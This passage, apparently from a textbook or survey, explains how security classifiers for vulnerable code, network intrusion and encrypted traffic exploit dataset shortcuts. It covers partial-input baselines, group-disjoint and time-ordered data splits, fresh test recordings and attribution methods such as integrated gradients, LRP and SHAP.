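Arp and colleagues tried this on the dataset behind the vulnerability detector VulDeePecker. They used 39,757 code snippets related to buffer errors, 26% of them labelled vulnerable. Reading a random sample by hand, they noticed that some buffer sizes seemed to appear in only one class. They then counted the sizes of character arrays across the dataset:

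| Buffer size | Occurrences | In snippets labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 75.7% |
| 32 | 116 | 99.1% |
| 100 | 6,364 | 67.8% |
| 128 | 26 | 92.3% |
| 1,024 | 100 | 96.0% |

Since 74% of all snippets are labeled harmless, knowing that a size is 3 or 100 helps little in predicting the label. The other three sizes are strong cues but occur only 242 times in total, so a classifier could not score high by relying on them alone.

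To find out what VulDeePecker used, Arp and colleagues computed attributions, which are scores for how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction. INT1, a placeholder that often stands for a buffer size, was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in 70.8% of training snippets, more than any other token. An opening bracket was in the top ten in 61.1%, although brackets are common in both classes. The team concluded that VulDeePecker relied on combinations of artifacts. However, the placeholders replace the actual numbers, so it is unclear how much information about buffer size the network received.

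The comparison with simple models is stronger evidence. One of these models was a linear classifier that used only 3-grams (runs of three consecutive tokens). Another was an ensemble of standard models assembled by the software AutoSklearn. The last column gives the true-positive rate, or recall, at a false-alarm rate of 2.9%.

| Model | Parameters | AUC | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 1,200,000 | 0.984 | 0.818 |
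| Linear model on 3-grams | 66,000 | 0.986 | 0.963 |
| AutoSklearn ensemble | 850,000 | 0.982 | 0.894 |

VulDeePecker reads tokens in order, which should help it follow data through a program. The linear model ignores order beyond three tokens, yet it missed 3.7% of the vulnerable snippets while VulDeePecker missed 18.2%. The two models had almost the same AUC, so comparing AUCs alone would have hidden this difference.

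Arp and colleagues used an even simpler baseline in their experiment on network traffic. Kitsune, which detects unusual traffic, computes 115 features for each packet and passes them to 12 autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce normal inputs and reproduce abnormal ones poorly. A final autoencoder combines their results. The test data was a 119-minute recording of a Wi-Fi network with three computers and nine connected devices, on which the dataset's creators simulated a Mirai botnet infection.

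The baseline counted packets in a sliding ten-second window. If Q1 and Q3 are the lower and upper quartiles of the counts in clean traffic, it treated traffic as normal when the count lay between

Q1 − 1.5 (Q3 − Q1) and Q3 + 1.5 (Q3 − Q1)

and as malicious otherwise. This rule reached an AUC of 0.998, compared with Kitsune's 0.968. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.6% of malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%.

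A plot of the traffic explains the result. When the attack begins after 74 minutes, the packet rate changes sharply and all harmless activity seems to stop, which suggests that someone may have merged separate recordings. This recording cannot show that Kitsune's complexity is worth having. Arp and colleagues do not conclude that Kitsune cannot detect other attacks, or that counting packets would catch Mirai on a real network, where the infection would probably be a tiny share of the traffic.

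Later traffic classifiers have had the same problem. *When Simple Model Just Works* follows up on an earlier finding that a simple baseline applied directly to the input often matched or beat deep learning.

### Partial-input baselines

A simple model that sees the whole input may succeed by using real evidence. A partial-input baseline avoids this ambiguity by withholding the evidence. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, give the procedure in four steps:

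1. Decide which part of the input to use.
2. Reduce every training and test example to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.

One way to check for shortcuts is to train a new model from scratch on only a part of the input that should not be enough for the task. If this model clearly beats always guessing the most common class, the dataset contains a cue that makes the task easier than intended. A model already trained on complete inputs is less suitable for this test, since it might fail on reduced inputs merely because they look unfamiliar.

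The method became well known through research on natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. In 2018, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right for 67.0% of the examples in SNLI, a standard dataset, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common answer.

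The cues came from how paid workers wrote the hypotheses. The workers received each premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three answers. To contradict a premise, they often used words such as "nobody" or "sleeping". To write something definitely true, they used more general wording, such as "animal" instead of "dog". Hypotheses that might be true tended to be longer because the workers added details such as a purpose. The best of three leading models of the time scored 93.4% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest.

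*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the test to ten datasets and recommended including it with every new one. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar cues in three datasets written by language models. Classifiers trained on the hypotheses from one of these datasets did better on the other two than on the human-written SNLI, so the models may write in similar ways.

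The same test works on security data. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* had shown that silence was informative, and *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) then masked the speech. Detectors could still effectively identify audio from text-to-speech systems when only the silence remained.

For vulnerable code, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, discarded the structure of each function and kept only how often each word appeared in it. They trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, on these counts. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares its F1 scores with the best published results they found:

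| Dataset | Word counts only | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 0.11 | 0.48 |

Word counts are partly relevant, because some of the words are names of functions that programmers often misuse. But Risse and colleagues also found that even a complete function usually doesn't contain enough information to judge whether it is vulnerable. They confirmed 151 vulnerable functions in samples from the three datasets, and every one was vulnerable only because of something outside it, such as what another function passes to it. For 82 of 90 functions labelled secure, they could construct a context that would make the function vulnerable. A detector that sees one function at a time therefore usually lacks the information it needs, so a high score is a warning that it may be relying on shortcuts.

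The low score on DiverseVul shows only that word counts do not predict its labels well. A high score shows that a cue exists, but not that a particular model uses it, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove that the published detectors use such cues.

### Addresses, ports and clocks in network data

In network data, a single metadata field is a natural partial input. D'hooge and colleagues tested the destination port, the number that identifies the service a connection is for, such as 80 for web pages. Researchers often remove addresses from their data but keep the port because some attacks target particular services.

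D'hooge and colleagues trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on the port alone. They balanced harmless and malicious traffic so that guessing would score 50%. These are the results for ten datasets, including one, NSL-KDD, that records the service instead of the port:

| Dataset | Accuracy from the port alone |
|---|---|
| CIDDS-002 | 96.3% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 91.8% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 91.7% |
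| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 89.7% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 75.7% |
| NSL-KDD, authors' own split | 75.4% |
| CIC-DoS2017 | 71.6% |
| CIDDS-001 | 71.2% |
| CTU-13 | 70.6% |
| ISCX-IDS2012 | 66.3% |

The port predicts best when attackers scan many ports while the simulated users visit only a few services, and poorly when both use the same ports. In the part of ISCX-IDS2012 with botnet traffic floods, almost all the attacks went to port 80, which ordinary browsing also used, and accuracy was only 57.9%.

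The source port gave accuracies from 60% to over 90%, even though it should be useless because the sender's operating system picks it more or less arbitrarily. This may be because Linux and Windows choose from different ranges, so a model can use the port to infer which kind of machine sent the traffic. Timestamps alone gave about 70% on UNSW-NB15 and at least 85% on the other datasets that had them, because the models learned when the attacks took place.

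These datasets are old, but newer ones have the same faults. In September 2026, Roy and Minu, in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, examined CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a collection of 3.6 million network flows for detecting attacks on connected devices. A flow summarizes the packets exchanged in one connection. After excluding ARP spoofing, in which the attacker intercepts traffic between other machines, they found that 99.5% of the remaining attack flows came from a single address. The dataset's creators had also recorded each kind of attack in a separate period.

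Roy and Minu trained four kinds of model on four sets of features and tested them on recordings not used in training. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless traffic, as a percentage. LightGBM is a gradient boosting method.

| Features | LightGBM | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except timestamps | 88.36 | 89.11 | 88.66 | 89.86 |
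| The same without host identifiers | 88.07 | 89.09 | 88.65 | 89.33 |
| Traffic behaviour only | 92.58 | 92.59 | 92.55 | 90.62 |
| Traffic behaviour and timestamps | 99.28 | 97.37 | 84.07 | 90.62 |

When Roy and Minu removed only the host identifiers, scores changed little, even though one address accounted for nearly all the attacks. The attacking machine appears in both the training and test recordings, so memorising it would not lower a model's score. Scores rose when they also removed ports and protocol details. They say these fields tied the models to the test network, but the evidence is weak because scores varied by six to eight points between three random splits of the data.

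The effect of timestamps is much clearer for individual attacks. LightGBM caught 35.7% of ARP spoofing from traffic behaviour alone, with little variation between splits. With timestamps, it caught 99.5%. The traffic forwarded in this attack looks like ordinary traffic on a local network, so most of this success came from the date.

Removing metadata can also show that the remaining features cannot detect a particular attack. DNS beaconing hides a malicious program's messages among ordinary lookups of web addresses. Three of the four models detected 27.8% of it when given every feature except timestamps, and none detected any when given only behavioural features. Roy and Minu attribute the 27.8% to the attacker's address, but they removed ports and protocol details along with the address, so those may also have contributed.

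### Ranking fields by their association with the label

A packet has too many fields for an analyst to examine them all closely. BiasSeeker, which Wang and colleagues introduced in January 2026, ranks them without training a classifier. It extracts the fields, converts them to numbers, discards constant and trivial ones, and scores how strongly each remaining field is associated with the label.

The score builds on mutual information, which measures how much knowing a field X reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

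I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

The sum runs over all combinations of values. It is zero if X and Y are independent. A field with a different value in every packet gets the highest possible score, because each value identifies one packet and therefore its label, but such a field is useless for new packets. BiasSeeker avoids this by using adjusted mutual information:

AMI(X, Y) = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I])

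Here E[I] is the average mutual information after randomly shuffling the labels, and H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable before anything else is known. For the field with unique values, shuffling does not change the mutual information, so the numerator and the score are zero. A field that matches the label exactly scores 1.

An analyst then examines the fields at the top of the list, decides whether each has a meaningful connection to the task, and sorts the suspects into three types:

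| Type | Examples | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-leakage identifiers | Addresses, ports, server names | Compare with how the creators labelled the data |
| Relative artifacts | Sequence numbers, timestamps | Replace absolute values with differences and score the field again |
| Task-agnostic fields | Window size, checksum, time to live | Compare the field's values between datasets |

Wang and colleagues applied BiasSeeker to 19 public datasets for classifying VPN traffic, malware traffic and encrypted applications. Addresses and ports ranked near the top in all three tasks. Replacing timestamps with the differences between them reduced their association with the label most for malware. The window size, which is how much data a machine is ready to receive, depended heavily on the network. Its distribution for the same applications differed by 2.36 between a fast, stable connection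 and a slow, unreliable one, on a scale where zero means identical. The distribution of packet length differed by 0.06.

They then hid the suspect fields from two classifiers, the pretrained network NetMamba and a decision tree, on six of the datasets. Replacing addresses and ports with zeros lowered both classifiers' accuracy on all six, by 0.8 to 10.9 percentage points. Hiding other suspect fields had mixed effects, sometimes raising accuracy. A high rank is therefore only a reason to investigate a field.

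### What these checks miss

Like out-of-distribution tests, these checks catch only the cues that someone has thought of. Several competitions had used the ASVspoof data before *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* reported that silence was a cue. In another of Arp and colleagues' experiments, unused template code helped classifiers identify programmers, and few auditors would have thought to check for it. Reading individual examples often does not help, because a pattern may be visible only across thousands of them.

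Checking parts of the input separately also misses cues that depend on a combination of parts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The two words together identified the answer, but either word alone was equally compatible with all three answers. A model could therefore use the code words to score 100% without understanding either sentence, but a model that saw only one sentence could do no better than chance.

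SNLI contains a natural example of a shortcut that a classifier can miss when it reads only the hypothesis. Such a classifier scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. With that one word, it solved 15% of the examples that had looked free of shortcuts.

BiasSeeker can miss the same kind of shortcut. Wang and colleagues argue that any field a model uses as a shortcut must have some association with the label, but a field that is informative only in combination with others may have none on its own. Such a field can score zero, as each code word does.

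A baseline can also be too simple to use a cue that a more complex model would find. In Roy and Minu's experiment, timestamps did not help the linear model because the attacks fell in several separate periods, and a linear model's score can only rise or fall steadily with time. Decision trees could pick out each period. D'hooge and colleagues similarly chose a random forest because attacks on ports 22 and 443 do not make the ports in between suspicious.

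Finally, many weak cues can add up to a strong one. Suppose a malware dataset has 1,000 irrelevant features, each of which agrees with the label for 55% of the files, independently of the others given the label. If half the files are malicious, each feature supplies about 0.007 of the 1 bit needed to determine the label, so none would stand out in a ranking of individual features. Yet a majority vote of all 1,000 would be right about 99.9% of the time. A simple model trained on every feature would learn to combine them and score highly, but real signs of malicious behaviour could produce the same score.

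## Splitting the data and collecting new tests

How a developer splits the data determines which shortcuts can raise a classifier's test score. If packets from one connection are in both the training set and the test set, the classifier can score well by recognising the connection. Keeping each connection in a single set prevents this, but the classifier may still recognise the machine, the recording or the week.

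In a group-disjoint split, no source of a chosen kind appears in both the training set and the test set. The source can be a flow, a host, a software project or anything else that several samples share.

| Split | What the sets cannot share | What they can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by item | The same packet, file or function | Near-identical items, connections, hosts, projects, dates |
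| By flow | Packets from one connection | Hosts, servers, recordings, dates |
| By host | Hosts of the chosen kind, such as those that open connections | The servers they contact, the network, dates |
| By project | Code from one project | Code copied between projects, the labelling method, dates |
| By time | A period of collection | Hosts, projects and malware families that persist |

Functions from one software project tend to share names, macros and formatting. If a project supplied mostly vulnerable functions, a detector can learn to recognise the project, and only a split by project keeps that from helping on the test set. No split can remove an artifact present throughout the collection. If all the malware came from Chinese app markets and all the harmless apps from Google Play, the store remains a cue in both the training and test sets.

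### Packets from the same connection

When two machines open a TCP connection, each picks a random starting number and counts the bytes it sends from there. Every packet carries these counts, so packets from the same connection have similar values, and packets from different connections almost never do. If some of a connection's packets are in the training set, a classifier can match a test packet to them by these counts and give it the same label, even though the counts have nothing to do with which website someone is visiting.

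Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, report that all previous work on classifying single packets had split the data by packet. They trained five published models and their own, Pcap-Encoder, to identify which of 120 websites an encrypted packet belonged to. These are the accuracies:

| Model | Split by packet | Split by flow |
|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% |
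| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% |
| netFound | 71.0% | 39.9% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6% | 77.3% |

The table may overstate the effect of the split, because Zhao and colleagues also trimmed the flow-split training set so that every website had a similar number of packets. In a cleaner comparison, which used only the packet split, they randomised the byte counts and timestamps in both training and test packets and retrained ET-BERT. Its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 52.2%. Hiding addresses had a much smaller effect. A random forest without them still scored 92.6% under the packet split, and the byte counts were among its most important features.

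Other header fields can also identify a connection. In their systematic review, *Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers*, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) list the packet identification number and the header checksum as examples. None of the studies they tabulated hid such fields. They then tested ET-BERT and YaTC on ten classes from each of two datasets with modern encryption. With their original preprocessing, the models averaged 91% and 93%. After the team randomised addresses, server names and the fields tied to a session or a time, the averages fell to 59% and 68%.

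### What pretraining adds

ET-BERT and its successors are pretrained models. An encoder first learns from unlabelled traffic, usually by filling in hidden bytes, and a small classifier on top of it then learns the task from labelled examples. Some of the models' designers hoped that the encoder would find patterns in encrypted content, although good encryption should leave none.

To see what the encoder had learned, Zhao and colleagues froze it and trained only the classifier on top. Under the flow split, ET-BERT's accuracy on the 120 websites was 10.9%. They also replaced ET-BERT's pretrained weights with random ones and trained the whole model under the packet split. Its accuracy was still 97.1%, so pretraining had added almost nothing to the high score on this task.

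Pcap-Encoder, which learns from packet headers, reached 71.0% with its encoder frozen, but tree-based models with hand-picked header fields did better. LightGBM's Macro-F1 (the plain average of the F1 scores for all classes) was 82.4%, compared with 63.7% for Pcap-Encoder. Without IP addresses, these scores fell to 40.6% and 13.0%. A flow split leaves a website's server addresses in both sets, which means that much of the performance that remained under this split came from recognizing addresses. A later test also did not reproduce Pcap-Encoder's advantage. Using frozen encoders on the same 120 websites, *ProtoTab* (2026) found that Pcap-Encoder scored below 10% and did worse than ET-BERT.

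Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* that encrypted traffic still contains something for pretraining to learn. They split the data by flow and hid addresses and ports, because they had found that leaving these visible raised ET-BERT's Macro-F1 from 60.0% to 85.2%. They then measured how well one byte predicts another a few places later. The mutual information was close to zero in the encrypted content but much higher in the parts of the protocol that remain readable, especially between neighbouring bytes.

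Their own model, AlignTraffic, learns to predict single bytes and to match two different encodings of the same traffic. Given the first five packets of a flow, it identified the website with 90.4% accuracy. Shuffling the contents of the last four packets lowered accuracy only to 89.0%, but shuffling just the first packet's contents lowered it to 61.1%. That first packet often contains the server's reply during connection setup, which is partly unencrypted.

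With its encoder frozen, AlignTraffic had a Macro-F1 of 64.2%, compared with 35.8% for the best of three earlier models. After full training it reached 89.2%, compared with 58.5% for the tree-based models. Zhao and colleagues' criticism therefore holds for the models they tested but not for pretraining in general. The gains depend on readable setup data. On single packets from the same websites, AlignTraffic scored 25.0%, while the tree-based models scored 63.7%. No model reached 26% on traffic from Tor, a network that wraps connections in further layers of encryption.

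### Hosts in both sets

Splitting by flow can still put the same machines in both the training and test sets. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, measured the effect by varying the share of source addresses that appeared in both sets. Raising that share from 0% to 100% increased accuracy by 33.3 points for a linear classifier and 32.1 for ET-BERT. When they hid addresses and ports in both sets and retrained, the same change increased accuracy by about 8 points. Retraining matters because hiding addresses only at test time lowered accuracy by 11–13 points for YaTC and NetMamba, and retraining restored almost all of that loss.

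So about three quarters of the benefit of shared hosts depended on the identifiers. The remaining 8 points could have come from subtler traces of a machine, such as its window size, or from test traffic that resembled the training traffic more closely.

In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues varied the number of packets kept from each flow. With one packet per flow, splitting by packet and splitting by flow gave nearly the same score, because no flow had related packets to separate. With all packets kept, splitting by packet gave scores 17.8 points higher on ISCXVPN, a collection of application traffic with and without a VPN, and 4.3 points higher on USTC-TFC, which contains traffic from ordinary applications and malware.

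They also compared a random split of flows with one in which no machine that opened a connection appeared in both sets. These are the Macro-F1 scores:

| Dataset and model | Random flows | Disjoint initiating hosts |
|---|---|---|
| ISCXVPN, linear classifier | 50.2% | 18.9% |
| ISCXVPN, YaTC | 78.3% | 23.2% |
| ISCXVPN, NetMamba | 72.6% | 23.6% |
| USTC-TFC, linear classifier | 97.8% | 74.1% |
| USTC-TFC, YaTC | 99.1% | 75.2% |
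| USTC-TFC, NetMamba | 98.7% | 75.4% |

Shortcuts probably explain only part of YaTC's 55-point drop on ISCXVPN. A different machine may run another version of an application or have a slower connection, so even a model without shortcuts would probably lose some accuracy. Holding out machines also reduces the variety of the training data. The comparison between models is easier to interpret because they all faced the same harder task. On ISCXVPN, the pretrained models' lead over the linear classifier shrank from more than 20 points to less than 5, so most of their apparent advantage did not carry over to new hosts.

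### Finding the source that matters

Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, compared splits on two datasets of encrypted traffic. 5G Traffic consists of 75 recordings, each of a single application. CESNET-QUIC22 contains four weeks of traffic from many users of a national research network. They trained the same model on both to identify the type of service, and got these Macro-F1 scores:

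| Split | 5G Traffic | CESNET-QUIC22 |
|---|---|---|
| Random flows | 0.992 | 0.781 |
| By recording (5G) or day (CESNET) | 0.567 | 0.780 |
| By server | 0.637 | 0.588 |

On CESNET-QUIC22, splitting by client or by time also made no difference, and only testing on new servers did. On 5G Traffic, however, keeping recordings separate between training and test data lowered the score by 42 points.

To find the right split in advance, Sharma and colleagues train a small decision tree on one identifier at a time, as a partial-input baseline, and test it under each split. On 5G Traffic, a tree given only the recording's identifier scored 0.983 when flows were split at random and zero when no recording appeared in both the training and test sets. On CESNET-QUIC22, the score for the server address alone fell from 0.772 to 0.026 when the data was split by server. They recommend the split under which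 every identifier scores about the same as always guessing the most common class.

By that standard, splitting 5G Traffic by recording is not strict enough, because the server address alone still scored 0.765, far above the 0.056 for always guessing the most common class. A low score for an identifier shows only that the split worked for that identifier. The model may still recognise the source from something else.

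The 5G result also shows that a split can change the task. The dataset's "metaverse" category has two applications, Roblox and Zepeto. In one split by recording, every Roblox flow went into the test set, so the model had to recognise Roblox as a metaverse service when Zepeto was the only metaverse application in its training data. Part of the 42-point drop therefore comes from testing on a new application as well as on new recordings.

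### Time order and near-duplicates

Malware comes in families whose members share much of their code. Removing exact copies from a dataset leaves these near-duplicates in place, because changing one byte makes a file count as different. In tenfold cross-validation, a developer divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. A relative of a test file then has about a 90% chance of being in the training data. If the test file has two relatives in the dataset, the chance that at least one is in the training data is about 99%. But a detector in use often has to classify files with no known relatives.

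Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect of such splits on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They tested DREBIN and MaMaDroid, a detector based on which functions in an app call which others. The table gives their F1 scores:

| Dates of the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold cross-validation, all dates mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 |
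| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

In the third row, a classifier can succeed by telling old apps from new ones, for instance by checking for functions that Android added only recently. The last row is the realistic test. Its lower scores again have several causes. The detectors could no longer rely on relatives of the test files or on any cues that had gone out of date, and they were also tested on genuinely new malware.

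These experiments led to a standard for time-aware tests, which *DRMD* (2025) sets out as three conditions. All training samples must be older than all test samples, the test samples must come from the same time window, and the share of malware in the test must be realistic. Since accuracy usually changes over the test period, Pendlebury and colleagues also proposed a summary score, the area under time. For scores P₁ to P_N in N successive periods, it is

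AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (P_k + P_{k+1}) / 2, where k runs from 1 to N − 1

For example, *AsmRAG* (2026) tested the malware detector EMBER on four successive groups of files from June 2023 to December 2024. Its F1 scores were 0.948, 0.936, 0.922 and 0.905, which give an AUT of 0.928. A buyer should also look at the individual scores, because the AUT alone does not show the decline.

The choice of years also affects results. In one arrangement of its data, *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) found that every classifier did much worse in 2016–2017 than in 2017–2018, while in three others the order was reversed. It calls this temporal luck and recommends averaging the AUT over several starting dates. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even regularly retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

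A time-ordered test also loses its value if developers use the test period to make decisions. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns against using that period to choose the final version of a model or its alarm threshold. The validation data should come from between the training and test periods. The dataset must also cover enough time. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot cannot show change over time, however it is split. Four weeks of CESNET-QUIC22 data were evidently too short a span for splitting by time to matter.

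### New recordings

Heartbleed is an attack that exploits a flaw in a widely used encryption library. The attacker sends a server a short message but claims it is much longer, and the server fills its reply with data from its memory. CIC-IDS-2017, the intrusion dataset from the previous section, includes examples of this attack. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, trained a random forest on 75% of the dataset and tested it on the rest. Its F1 score for Heartbleed was a perfect 1.0.

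The test set had as few as three Heartbleed examples. Even if they were independent, detecting all three would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Setting aside more of the same data for testing would not have helped much, because all the attacks followed one pattern. The attacker had never closed the connection between messages, so the total time between the server's packets was unusually long. Jacobs and colleagues found this pattern using a small decision tree that copied the classifier.

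They then used the same attack tool to run 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks, but closed the connection once the server had leaked its data. The attacks still succeeded, with packets about as large as before, but the classifier detected none of the attacks.

No split of the original dataset could have produced this result, because the dataset contained no Heartbleed attacks with a closed connection. The main advantage of collecting new data is that the tester can break a correlation that holds throughout the old data. The experiment would be more conclusive with a control set of new attacks that leave the connection open, because some other difference between the old and new recordings might have contributed to the failure.

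Data from a different site tests many correlations at once, but a poor result is harder to explain. Jacobs and colleagues also tested nPrintML, an intrusion detector that reads individual bits of packet headers. It had an F1 score of 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017, but on about 4,000 flows from a university campus, it detected none of the 1,344 denial-of-service attempts and 14.3% of the port scans. The campus labels came from another intrusion detection system's alerts, so some may be wrong, but labeling errors are unlikely to explain a detection rate of zero.

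Classifiers sometimes pass such tests. Liu and colleagues trained AlignTraffic on traffic from one region and tested it, without retraining, on traffic from two Chinese cities. Its Macro-F1 was 96.1% in Beijing and 88.7% in Xi'an, compared with 95.4% and 84.0% for an existing industrial classifier.

New data may also be needed because the old data does not contain what its users assume. Wickramasinghe and colleagues looked for standard encryption protocols in the datasets used for many encrypted-traffic classifiers. They classed 98.9% of the sessions in ISCXVPN and 94.7% of those in USTC-TFC as unencrypted. Yu and colleagues used these two datasets in their comparison of hosts, so their results may be weak evidence about modern encrypted traffic.

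### Choosing a split

The test set should differ from the training data in the same ways that the data in deployment will. A company that monitors its own network will mostly see new connections from machines it already knows. It can therefore split the data by time and keep each connection entirely in one set. Excluding every machine seen in training from the test set would be too strict. The address of one of the company's own servers may even be legitimate evidence.

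A vendor whose detector has to work on customers' networks needs to test it on new hosts. The hosts in one collection usually share a network, so the vendor also needs recordings from another network. A tool that finds vulnerable code needs a split by project if it will scan unfamiliar projects, or a split by time if it will scan later versions of a project it was trained on. A malware detector needs a time-ordered test with a realistic share of malware, however else the developer splits the data.

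Separating several sources at once quickly reduces the usable data. Suppose flows are spread evenly across client-server pairs, and a developer assigns 80% of clients and 80% of servers to training and the rest to testing. Then 64% of the flows connect a training client to a training server, and 4% connect a test client to a test server. The other 32% connect a training machine to a test machine, so the developer has to discard them.

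Readers cannot judge a result from the name of its split alone. Yu and colleagues recommend reporting what counts as one sample, which source defines the groups, and how many hosts, address pairs or flows the two sets share. An auditor should also count the examples of each class in both sets. When Sharma and colleagues split 5G Traffic by recording, six of the fifteen applications had no test examples. If the split that matches the intended use leaves classes without test examples, the developer needs to collect more data before the score can support a claim about that use.

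## Finding which parts of an input drive a prediction

When a classifier's score drops under a stricter split, something in the old test must have helped it, but the drop rarely shows what. Attribution methods can narrow this down by scoring how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction.

Explanation methods differ in how they define the contribution of each part of an input to a prediction. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) divides them into white-box methods, which need access to the neural network's internals, and black-box methods, which need only its outputs.

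### Gradients and integrated gradients

Suppose a detector measures traces of packing, a, and signs of malicious behaviour, b, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its malware score is

f(a, b) = min(1, 3a + b)

A file with a = 1 and b = 1 gets the maximum score of 1.

The simplest white-box method uses the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how much the score would change if feature i changed very slightly. For this file, both gradients are zero because the sum 3a + b is 4, so far above the cap that a small change to either feature has no effect. The gradients are correct, but they make both features look irrelevant.

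Integrated gradients avoids this problem by comparing the input x with a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of evidence. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and accumulates the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at a number of points. With a baseline of (0, 0), four points are enough here:

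| α | Input | Score | Gradient for a | Gradient for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | (0.125, 0.125) | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.375 | (0.375, 0.375) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.625 | (0.625, 0.625) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.875 | (0.875, 0.875) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Each feature moved by 1, so packing gets an attribution of 0.75 and behaviour gets 0.25. They add up to 1, the difference between the file's score and the baseline's. This property, called completeness, is a useful check on the calculation.

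The attributions depend on the baseline. The first baseline, an empty file, scores lower than this file, and the attributions explain the difference. If the baseline is instead (0, 1), which represents unpacked malware, both attributions are zero because the score is already 1 at the start and the file scores no higher.

### Relevance propagation and heatmaps

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and works backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one added to its sum. If neuron j added z_jk to the sum of neuron k, then j's relevance is

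r_j = Σ_k [z_jk / (Σ_i z_ik + ε)] × r_k

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Except for the change ε introduces, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. In the example, packing adds 3 to the sum and behaviour adds 1, so LRP assigns 0.75 to packing and 0.25 to behaviour, as integrated gradients did.

Grad-CAM is for convolutional networks. Their filters produce feature maps, grids that record how strongly a learned pattern appears in each region. For a class score s and feature maps A^f with D₁ × D₂ cells, Grad-CAM computes one weight per map and then adds up the weighted maps:

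w_f = (1 / D₁D₂) × Σ ∂s/∂A^f_ij, heatmap = Σ_f w_f A^f

Averaging the gradients can hide opposing effects. For example, if a feature map has two cells, both equal to 1, and the gradient is +1 in the first and −1 in the second, the weight is zero and the heatmap is blank. A variant, HiResCAM, multiplies gradients and feature maps cell by cell before adding, so it would show +1 and −1.

Both methods can be coarse. The heatmaps for malware images in *Through the Static* (Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti, 2025) have 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers about 21,000 bytes of a one-megabyte file.

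### Surrogates for a single prediction

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA are black-box methods that make altered copies of an input, record the classifier's output for each copy, and fit a simple surrogate model to the results. The surrogate's coefficients are the attributions.

LIME removes features at random and fits the linear model g that minimises

Σᵢ π(x̃ᵢ) × (f(x̃ᵢ) − g(x̃ᵢ))²

where the x̃ᵢ are the altered copies and π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. SHAP uses a different weighting, which makes the coefficients equal to Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score over all the orders in which the features could arrive.

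In the example, whichever feature is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so SHAP gives 0.5 to packing and 0.5 to behaviour. Integrated gradients gave packing three times as much attribution as behaviour. Both calculations are correct, and each pair of attributions adds up to 1.

LEMNA, designed for security, combines several linear models to follow a curved decision boundary more closely. It also encourages neighbouring features to have similar coefficients, which suits bytes and instructions but tends to highlight long stretches of the input.

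None of these attributions shows that a feature was necessary for the prediction. Without its packing traces, the example file would still score 1, because its behaviour alone is enough for that score.

### The header in MalConv

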